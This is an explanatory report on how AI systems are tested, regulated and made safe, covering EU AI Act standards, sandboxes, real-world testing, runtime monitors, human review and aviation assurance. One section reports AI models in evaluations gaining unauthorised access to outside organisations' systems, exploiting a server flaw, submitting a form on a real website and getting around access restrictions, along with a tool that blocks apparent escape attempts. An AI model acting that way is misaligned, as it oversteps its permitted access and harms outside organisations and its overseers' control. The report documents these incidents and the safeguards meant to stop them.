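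The draft also requires providers to take account of the "state of the art", which it defines as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. A provider could therefore reasonably leave out a new verification method that few companies use. Regulators may have to name such methods if they want providers to use them.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, goes into more technical detail. It covers attacks such as planting false examples in the training data or altering an input so that the model makes a mistake. For example, applicants might hide text in a CV to raise their scores from a hiring tool. The draft requires tests against relevant attacks, states what the tester should assume the attacker knows, and includes a clause on acceptance criteria. It does not guarantee protection against all attacks, and a provider may replace a technique that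 is not reasonably attainable if it can justify the alternative.

The accuracy standard is unlikely to contain a single pass mark. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will offer terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. No one accuracy level could suit both a hiring tool and a cancer detector. The committee is also working on a standard for evaluating computer vision systems. Standards for particular tasks seem more likely to contain useful numbers, because they can at least make two companies measure the same thing.

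### Who writes the standards

The original deadline for the standards was April 2025, later moved to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, to save time, a standard could skip its final formal vote if the public enquiry had a positive result. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. As a safeguard, the Commission will check each standard it requested before the enquiry starts, according to the European trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

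Kilian and colleagues describe committees in which large companies dominate and big US technology and consulting firms often supply most of the members. Small companies and civil society groups rarely have the staff to take part. This imbalance matters because a standard that explains how to weigh a right against a business purpose involves more than engineering. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency of the process. In May 2026 the Ombudsman praised the Commission's cooperation but wrote that important issues remained.

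Access to the standards is also a problem. Kilian and colleagues put the usual price of a standard at €100 to €300, and the committee has about 35 in its programme. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public must have free access to them. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have since sued the Commission to protect their copyright. The outcome could affect whether a rejected job applicant can find out, without paying, which tests a hiring tool should have passed.

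### Does self-assessment certify paperwork?

Critics argue that a provider who sets its own threshold, runs its own test and signs its own declaration has shown only that it completed the paperwork. Levy and Perl's proposal for a publicly set failure rate is one response. The objection becomes stronger once harmonised standards apply. If a standard contains only procedures, a provider that follows them gains the presumption of conformity. An authority that thinks the tool makes too many mistakes must then prove that the tool's accuracy is not "appropriate", without an official figure to compare it with.

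Defenders reply that no fixed number could suit every use. An acceptable miss rate for software that picks out urgent scans depends on whether a radiologist reads the remaining scans the same day or a month later. A legal minimum for hiring software would have to favour one of several conflicting measures of fairness, and it would be unreliable for small groups unless the law also required a sample size.

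They can also point to aviation's good record with rules that govern how software is developed. But the comparison only partly supports the Act, because aviation's rules are based on published target failure rates. The provider of a hiring tool has no published target, and the person who reviews its evidence may be a colleague.

The defenders' best argument is that authorities can enforce process duties, sometimes with simple statistics. Suppose a provider decides that its tool may wrongly reject at most 1% of clearly qualified applicants, and reports no errors in a test of 100 such applicants. By the zero-failure bound, the true rate could be as high as 3%, so the test does not support the provider's claim. Supporting it would take a test of about 300 with no errors. An authority can reject the provider's evidence on this basis even if the law sets no maximum error rate. It can also check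 whether the provider chose the 1% before seeing the results.

This kind of enforcement can't deal with a provider that chooses a lenient limit. If the company had decided that rejecting 5% was acceptable, 100 applicants would have been enough. An authority could call that limit too lenient, but it would need a benchmark to argue this convincingly. It would also need staff who look for such problems, which New York's enforcement of its hiring-audit law lacked.

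The critics therefore seem right that some thresholds should come from outside the company, and the defenders seem right that thresholds can't be the same for every use. A workable rule might set a maximum error rate for one task, such as screening CVs, and specify the metric, the sample size and the groups to test. Kilian and colleagues note that threshold-based standards leave companies free to choose how to reach the required level. Kilian runs an AI testing company that could gain from such rules, but the point is still valid.

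The Commission could also set the acceptable error rate itself. Article 41 lets it adopt "common specifications" when the standards bodies miss their deadline or produce an inadequate standard. A public body would then make this decision, instead of a committee in which large suppliers have the most influence.

### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that includes systems for hiring and loan decisions. A company decides whether its own system is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If the system is high-impact, the company must have a plan for managing risk, arrange human supervision, explain the main grounds for the system's results as far as is technically possible, and keep records of its safety measures. The law encourages outside certification but does not require it. Fines are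 limited to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose any for at least the first year. The rules set a threshold for the computing power used to train the largest models, but they set no maximum error rate.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 closer to the European one. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and employers to carry out yearly impact assessments. Legislators delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that applies from January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments. It requires an employer to tell applicants that it uses such a system, explain a decision that goes against them, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. This may help an applicant whose CV the software misread. But nobody can tell from one person's explanation that a tool rejects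 a whole group too often. That takes data on many applicants, which only the employer or the supplier is likely to have.

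## When may an unproven system be tried on people?

Some of the evidence the AI Act requires can come only from real use. A company can test its hiring tool on old CVs, but to learn whether recruiters notice a bad score, it has to give the tool to recruiters who have jobs to fill. If the tool is poor, applicants may miss out on those jobs before anyone has established whether it is acceptable. Testing a braking system on a public road also puts pedestrians at risk without their consent.

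The Act allows real-world testing before a system goes on the market. This is temporary testing of the system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. If the provider meets certain conditions, the test does not count as putting the system on the market, so the system does not need a conformity assessment first. The Act's outright bans on some uses of AI still apply. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that a company can't avoid the conditions by calling its product a "beta", because supplying a system free of charge can also count as putting it on the market.

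Providers can run such a test inside a regulatory sandbox, where an authority guides the project, or outside one with an authority's permission.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. As Ahern explains in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), the British government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, modelled the idea on clinical trials of drugs, and Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox in 2016.

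Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the provider and the authority agree on a plan that covers the aims, methods and duration of the project. The authority advises on risks and can stop the work if it finds a serious risk that can't be adequately reduced. A provider that follows the plan and the advice in good faith faces no administrative fines but is still liable for any damage.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report "positively into account", but it creates no presumption of conformity. Some providers would like such a presumption, since they may otherwise have to prove the same things twice. Ahern also describes the worry, known as "risk-washing", that customers will mistake participation for proof of safety. Withholding the presumption seems right, because a project may involve very little testing. Buscemi,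 Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *The Sandbox Configurator*, expect some participants to want only legal guidance, and an exit report from such a project would contain no evidence about how often the system fails.

Every EU country was supposed to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, but the European Union moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The Commission must also adopt common rules for sandboxes. It took comments on a draft until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*), but had not adopted any rules by 1 April (European Parliament Think Tank, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, 2026). The think tank also warns that some national authorities may have far more resources than others, and that providers may choose the least strict authority.

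Practical experience is limited so far. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a simulated sandbox that began in May 2025, followed two medical AI products and produced its final report in March 2026. The simulation gave officials useful practice, but two products are too few to show whether sandboxes protect patients.

### Testing outside a sandbox

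The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets the conditions for testing outside a sandbox. The provider of the hiring tool would first write a plan describing the aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring of the test, and send it to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An overworked authority could therefore let a test go ahead without reading the plan.

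The provider then registers the test in an EU database. Tests for the police, migration and border authorities go into a section that the public cannot see. The provider must be based in the EU or appoint a representative there, and it may send test data outside the EU only with legal safeguards.

The test may last up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The provider must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It must also give employers the information they need to decide whether to take part, and sign an agreement with those who do that sets out each side's responsibilities.

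Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent freely, after a clear explanation of the test and of how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can demand the deletion of their data. But a job applicant may still feel unable to refuse when the employer asks.

Asking for consent can also make the results less representative. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of applicants, and 30% of its members agree to take part, compared with 60% of everyone else. The minority would then make up only about 5% of participants, which makes it harder to detect unfair treatment of that group. In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, women were included unless they opted out, and almost none did.

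Law enforcement bodies may test a system on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on those people, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards.

Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Reversing a decision can be hard in practice. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, for example, someone else may already have the job by the time the employer notices. It would be safer to interview everyone whom either the tool or a recruiter selects. No applicant would then lose an interview because of the tool, and the employer would also learn about people whom the tool would have rejected.

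The provider must report any serious incident. It must also immediately reduce the risk, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test. Authorities can inspect without warning. The provider is liable for damage under existing law, but Article 60 does not require it to hold insurance. An injured person may still have to prove the claim in court.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. The 2026 amendment extended it to products such as medical devices and lifts. It also added the EU AI Act's *Article 60a*, which lets each country decide whether to allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and some other products that have their own approval rules. A country that allows them must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it.

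| | Hiring tools, medical devices (Article 60) | Cars, aircraft, machinery (Article 60a) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Authority approves the plan; 30 days' silence can be enough | Provider and authority must agree on the plan |
| Registration in the EU database | Required | Not required |
| Maximum duration | Six months, plus six | Six months, plus six |
| Participants' consent | Required, except in some police tests | Required, except in some police tests |
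| Decisions must be reversible | Yes | No |
| Provider liable for damage | Yes | Yes |

The lack of a reversibility condition is understandable, because nobody can reverse a collision and such a condition would have ruled out most road tests. It is less clear why a test of a hiring tool must be registered when a test of a car need not be. Countries may require more than Article 60a does, and they must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

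The amendment also made the testing plan part of the sandbox plan, which resolves part of an overlap between two articles. Article 60 covers tests outside sandboxes, but Article 76 requires authorities to check that tests inside sandboxes also comply with Article 60, so it was unclear whether a provider in a sandbox needed two plans. The EU's AI Office may also open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

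The amendment did not solve the problem of secrecy. Authorities that run sandboxes publish annual reports, or at least summaries, but an individual exit report is public only if the provider agrees. Outside sandboxes there is no exit report, and the provider has to tell only the authority how the test ended. If a hiring tool does badly, other employers and applicants may never find out. EU law on drug trials is stricter and requires a summary of the results, whatever they are, within a year of the trial's end.

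The new testing provisions became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Companies may have little reason to use them yet, because the high-risk requirements for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a provider can sell its tool without passing the conformity assessment that a test would help it prepare for.

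### How much can a year of testing show?

Suppose a company tests software at a hospital that sees 100 emergency patients a day, and the software decides how urgently each patient needs care. In six months, it would handle about 18,000 patients. If it seriously harmed none of them, the zero-failure bound would put its rate of serious harm below about 1 in 6,000. After a year and 36,500 patients, still with no serious harm, the bound would be about 1 in 12,000.

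At a small hospital with 20 emergency patients a day, a year without harm would support an upper limit on the harm rate no lower than 1 in 2,400 patients. Software that seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000 would have a 48% chance of seriously harming no one that year.

The company could gather more evidence in the same time by adding hospitals, but this would expose more patients. If the software turned out to harm 1 patient in 1,000, a test on 36,500 people would hurt about 36 of them. Both the evidence and the harm depend mainly on the number of people, but Article 60 limits only the length of the test, so the authority needs to look closely at how many people the plan includes.

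It could require the company to test in stages, perhaps starting with 300 patients, continuing to 3,000 if all goes well, and only then to 30,000. If no one were harmed, the stages would support upper limits on the rate of harm of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in turn. Software that harms 1 patient in 1,000 would have a 95% chance of injuring at least one of the first 3,000, so the testers would probably notice the problem long before 36 people were hurt.

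Some harms, such as the interval cancers in MASAI, also take too long to appear within the time limit. A company could stop using its software after a year and continue to follow the patients, but MASAI's recruitment alone took 20 months. The authority can waive the limit within a sandbox, so sandboxes are better for studying slow outcomes. The AI Act also leaves in place the separate rules for clinical studies of medical devices.

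### What medical research does differently

Before a drug trial starts, an ethics committee independent of the researchers decides whether the knowledge likely to be gained justifies the risk. Article 60 keeps any ethics review that other laws require but does not add one. A company testing a hiring tool usually does not need an ethics review, so the market surveillance authority may be the only outsider to consider whether the test is fair to applicants.

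Medical researchers also ask whether there is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. MASAI met this condition. Radiologists had good reason to hope that the software would find more cancers, but they also had good reason to fear that cancers would be missed if only one person read most images. Assigning women at random therefore did not mean knowingly giving either group worse care.

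The same principle would rule out some tests of the hiring tool. If tests on old CVs already show that the tool rejects qualified women more often than recruiters do, the company has no good reason to try it on women applying for jobs before fixing it. A laboratory test can provide enough evidence to show that a trial would be wrong, even if it doesn't provide enough to justify selling the product.

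Large medical trials also have stopping rules, which researchers write before the trial so that their hopes for the product don't influence the decision to stop. An independent committee reviews the results as they come in. For example, suppose a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable, and the rule is to stop if at least three of the first 300 patients are harmed. A system with that rate would have a 0.4% chance of being stopped. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance would be 58%, so the committee would need further checks after the first 300 patients.

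The Act's duty to act on serious incidents is weaker than a rule that sets in advance when a test must end, because some harms can be seen only in the combined results. Unlawful discrimination can count as a serious incident, but the provider might not compare results across groups until the test is over. An authority could require comparisons at fixed points during the test and state in advance what difference would end it.

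### Who agrees on behalf of bystanders?

The Act defines a subject of real-world testing as a person who "participates" in it. A passenger in a test car clearly participates, but it is less clear whether a pedestrian crossing in front of the car does. The exception that lets police test without consent suggests that passers-by count as subjects, since the police would hardly need it for people who did not. But a carmaker would then need consent from everyone its cars pass, which is impossible. In practice, the authority that approves the test has to decide on the pedestrians' behalf.

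US rules let researchers try a new emergency treatment on unconscious patients without consent, but the researchers must first consult the local community and announce the study, and later publish the results. The treatment must also have some prospect of benefiting the patients themselves. A pedestrian gets no such benefit from a test car, at least during the test, which is a reason to demand even lower risks from car tests than from emergency research.

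Keeping the fleet small is one way to limit those risks. If test cars drive one of every 1,000 miles driven in a city and are ten times as deadly per mile as human drivers, total road deaths rise by 0.9%. The people who live where the cars drive bear this added risk, and they currently have little say, even after a product is in service. Waymo, for example, refused the Austin school district's request to stop driving when students travel to and from school.

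Police testing facial recognition in an ordinary street could probably use the exception, because asking every passer-by for consent would defeat the purpose of the test. But being wrongly stopped and questioned is a negative effect, so officers could not act on the system's alerts. They could instead put volunteers on the watchlist, have them walk past the camera among the crowd, and measure how often the system misses a volunteer or wrongly flags someone else.

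The police would have to count the results for each ethnic group before deleting the data, which South Wales Police had not done. Police tests are registered in the non-public part of the database, so people scanned without being asked could not look up the test afterwards. Publishing the place, dates and overall results after a test ends would give them some protection without interfering with the test.

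### When a test reaches outsiders by accident

The rules above assume that the tester knows the system is acting on the real world. This assumption has failed in evaluations of AI agents, which browse websites and run programs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

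One of these incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the incident. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A stopping rule could not have helped between January and August, because nobody knew about the incident.

In October, Anthropic reported further cases from evaluations and internal use in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). One model used a software flaw to run commands on a server, another submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and others got around access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it notified each agency. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders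 cannot easily check its assessment of the impact.

The EU's testing rules fit such cases poorly. The Act does not generally apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer who believes an evaluation is a closed simulation has no reason to submit a testing plan or register the test. If the simulation turns out to be connected to the internet, the people and organisations affected will have had no warning and no chance to refuse.

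Developers can reduce this risk by checking before a run that the test computer cannot reach an outside address, and by blocking and recording any attempt to do so during the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that does part of this. When a model seems to be trying to escape a test, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects outsiders, but the evaluations will give less direct evidence of how the models behave on real websites.

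## What can be done where proof and testing fall short?

Engineers can limit the harm a learned model is able to do, so that safety depends less on evidence about the model. For example, a test computer that cannot reach the internet protects outsiders even if nobody knows how the AI agent on it will behave. Engineers apply the same idea to cars and aircraft. They can also have people review the model's output, keep measuring its errors after release, and set out all the evidence in one argument that others can challenge.

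### Narrowing the operating domain

The simplest option is to limit where and when the system runs. SMIRK's brake works at up to 70 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so halving the limit to 35 km/h would reduce it from about 24 metres to 6 on a dry road. The detector would then only have to recognise pedestrians who are close and therefore large in the image.

One limit can depend on another. For example, the top speed may be lower in rain. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European aviation safety agency, asks applicants to define such linked limits and to describe what happens when the system does not perform as expected.

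A narrower domain reduces the benefit as well as the risk. An automatic brake that switches off at dusk can't help after dark, when most US pedestrian deaths happen. The car also has to detect when it leaves the domain. A light sensor can do this for dusk, but recognising "clear weather" may require another learned model.

### A simple controller that takes over

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design called Simplex. A complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a simple, verified one takes over when a monitor detects danger.

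Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can do nothing except brake at 8 m/s². Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The monitor measures the car's speed v and its distance d from the obstacle.
2. It works out the worst thing the learned controller could do before the next check, which here is to accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds.
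3. It checks whether the backup could still stop the car after that.
4. If so, the learned controller stays in charge. If not, the backup brakes immediately.

The condition in step 3 is

d > 0.1v + ½ · 3 · 0.1² + (v + 0.3)² / (2 · 8)

At 20 m/s, the car could travel 2 metres before the next check and would then need 25.8 metres to stop, so the backup takes over about 27.8 metres from the obstacle. If the car can stop in time at one check, it can still do so at the next, whichever controller acts in between, so by induction it never hits the obstacle.

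This proof doesn't depend on any property of the neural network, so the network can be any size and the developer can retrain it without repeating the proof. But the proof assumes that the measured distance is correct and the brakes deliver 8 m/s². On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the backup would act far too late.

The US Air Force uses a similar design in F-16s flown by human pilots. If the pilot loses consciousness and the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control and pulls up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

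### When the monitor is wrong

The design depends on a monitor that also makes mistakes. Suppose the learned controller creates a danger once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1% of those dangers. One danger per million hours then goes undetected. Showing that rate directly would take three million hours without a failure. Testing the parts separately takes about 30,000 failure-free hours for the controller and about 300 staged dangers for the monitor, which must catch them all.

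This saving is real only if the staged dangers resemble those that the controller creates in use. They may not, especially if the monitor and the controller share a camera. If fog causes half of the dangers and also keeps the monitor from detecting them, the monitor misses one danger about every 20,000 hours instead of every million. A radar monitor is less likely to fail at the same time as a camera-based controller.

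False alarms also cause harm. Ten checks a second make 36,000 an hour, so a monitor with one false alarm in 100,000 checks would stop the car unnecessarily about every three hours. If one in 100,000 of these stops led to a crash, false alarms would cause 3.6 crashes per million hours, while missed dangers would cause at most one. Without a monitor, up to 100 dangers per million hours could end in a crash, so the car would still be much safer with one, but false alarms would cause most of the remaining crashes. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more dangers through.

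Some systems also lack a safe fallback. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. SMIRK discards a detection and does not brake if the image looks unlike its training data. This prevents some ghost braking, but SMIRK could also discard a correct detection of a child in an unusual coat.

### Does human review catch mistakes?

A person can act as the monitor instead. The difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite information that contradicts it.

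In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how racially biased AI recommendations affect people's hiring choices. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. HR Dive reports that they followed a severely biased AI's recommendations about 90% of the time, which means they passed on most of its bias.

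Bias was 13% lower among participants who first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious stereotypes. This is a modest improvement for an employer that relies on its recruiters to correct an unfair tool.

No real job was at stake in the experiment, but a European Commission study gives little reason to expect experienced recruiters to be more careful. In that study, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, and they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

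Advice from an AI can improve people's average accuracy even when they are poor at catching its mistakes. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compares people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 for students). If the overall effects stayed the same for any AI, its feedback would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 26% of the time. But the readers were not working as a safeguard, since the AI's mistakes made them less accurate.

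Experience helps people resist an AI's wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Real products should be wrong less often than this, but that may make readers less alert to the mistakes that remain.

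Training in AI does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received correct ones, although they could choose whether to consult the suggestions.

One sensible precaution is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer, as the MASAI trial asked radiologists to do with the software's marks. Another is to test the reviewers. EASA requires applicants to verify that users can oversee the system, and it considers reliance excessive once users can no longer do so.

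### Measuring after release

Even a long trial misses rare failures. Software that seriously harms 1 emergency patient in 100,000 would probably harm nobody in a year-long test at one hospital with 36,500 patients. If 50 hospitals of the same size then adopt it, it will handle about 1.8 million patients in its first year and seriously harm about 18. People will be hurt before anyone can detect the failure, so it matters how quickly someone notices.

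Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The provider must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but 10 if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. For medical devices, which already have their own rules for reporting injuries, the Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights laws.

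Incident reports work best for harms that people can see, such as a death, and will rarely reveal that a hiring tool treats one group unfairly. The number of reports also means little unless we know how often the system was used, since ten injuries among 20,000 patients are far worse than ten among two million.

### When does an update need new evidence?

Monitoring is useful only if the developer can fix the problems it finds, and each fix creates a system that nobody has tested. In 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA the power to approve some updates to medical AI in advance, under what the agency calls a predetermined change control plan.

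For example, the maker of software that reads mammograms may want to retrain it for another brand of machine. The plan describes that change, its benefits and risks, the data and tests the maker will use, and the results the new version must achieve. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the maker wants the software to detect a different disease, the plan does not cover the release.

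Such a plan needs to limit the number of attempts. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If a maker tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The maker could prevent this by setting aside a final set of test images and using it only once.

More generally, an update calls for new evidence wherever it changes something that the old evidence assumed.

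| Change | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Proof of a backup controller that assumes nothing about the network | Proofs and tests of the network; user studies if its advice changes noticeably |
| New chip or software library | Checks of the training data | Comparison of old and new outputs; proofs that assumed the old arithmetic |
| New hospital or city | Proofs about the same network and inputs | Error rates on local cases |
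| New alert threshold | Stored scores from earlier tests | Error rates; staff workload and response |
| New screen layout | Tests of the network alone | Tests of human oversight |

Aviation follows this principle. Approval doesn't carry over automatically if the computer running a model changes. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA then expects an analysis of which objectives the developer has to meet again.

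### Putting the evidence into a safety case

These measures produce different kinds of evidence, and someone has to judge whether the combined evidence is enough. A safety case sets out that judgement as an argument. The UN rules for driverless cars require one, as does UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns machine learning. SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, which covers safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

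A much shortened case for a brake like SMIRK might look like this:

- Claim: The brake is acceptably safe on single-lane country roads, in clear daytime weather, at up to 70 km/h.
  - Argument: The brake can cause harm by missing a pedestrian, braking without reason or operating outside these conditions, and each risk is acceptably low.
    - Claim: It rarely misses a pedestrian.
      - Evidence: On figures kept out of training, the network misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
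      - Evidence: An audit confirms that the training images show pedestrians from every angle.
    - Claim: It rarely brakes without reason.
      - Evidence: The network makes false detections in at most 0.1% of images.
      - Evidence: Further checks reject unfamiliar images and impossible detections.
    - Claim: It switches off outside its operating domain.
      - Evidence: It does so in track tests at dusk, in rain and above 70 km/h.

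Writing the argument down makes its gaps easier to find. Suppose the radar picks up a harmless object, such as a signpost on a bend, five times an hour, and the camera takes ten images each time. At a false-detection rate of 0.1% per image, the network would make one false detection every 20 hours. The further checks would have to stop 99.8% of these to reduce ghost braking to once in 10,000 hours. The tree contains no evidence that they do, or that simulator results hold on a real road. The main claim could therefore be false even if all the evidence is correct.

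### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

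Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and he suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for risks. Other defenders of safety cases propose a more systematic remedy, writing each reason for doubt into the argument. In the example above, one doubt would be "the network may recognise simulated figures but not real people". The authors must then either answer the doubt with evidence or list it as a remaining risk. Independent reviewers, who gain nothing from approval, can add their own doubts.

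A written list of doubts about a system's safety lets a reviewer check whether the developers have answered them. But the list contains only doubts that somebody thought of, and a team that is sure its product is safe may list only those it can easily answer. The reviewers' independence therefore probably matters more than the list itself, though few experiments have measured whether either one leads to better decisions.

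### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have had to combine all these methods because tests of a learned model fall far short of showing that it meets the industry's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. EASA calls its approach learning assurance. The definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote describes it as planned and systematic work to show, "at an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process.

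The developer first defines the operating domain and the requirements, then collects data and checks that they are accurate and cover the domain, trains the model, and tests it on independent data. EASA also wants a calculated limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs. Next, the developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer, shows that the conversion has not made the model worse, and verifies the complete system against the original requirements. Once the aircraft is in service, the developer can use recorded data to detect drift, and investigators can use them to explain accidents.

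EASA also classifies systems by how much authority the human keeps. At level 1, the system only informs or advises. At level 2, it makes decisions and acts on them under human oversight, and at level 3 the human has little or no control in real time. The agency told aviation authorities in September 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggested they ask whether the human can realistically do what is expected when something goes wrong (EASA).

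Developers still have to choose their own tools and methods for many of these objectives, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out.

The rules are also not final. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications that would apply the AI Act's requirements to aviation, and AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal was due in 2026. In June 2026, the agency published a draft that extends its technical guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026).

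The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to give Europe and the United States a common process. It covers the steps from data to the installed system, but not for the most critical functions. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE. The first edition leaves out human factors and information security. The responsible committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 and worked examples for June 2027.

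EASA is concerned that the standard will arrive too late for its own rules. The FAA objects that the standard focuses on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the installed system meets them.

The FAA's objection is strong because reviewers can't check a network's weights line by line as they can written code, and the same process can produce networks that behave differently. An audit of the process would have given the same result for all 50 of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, even though they differed widely in a stress test.
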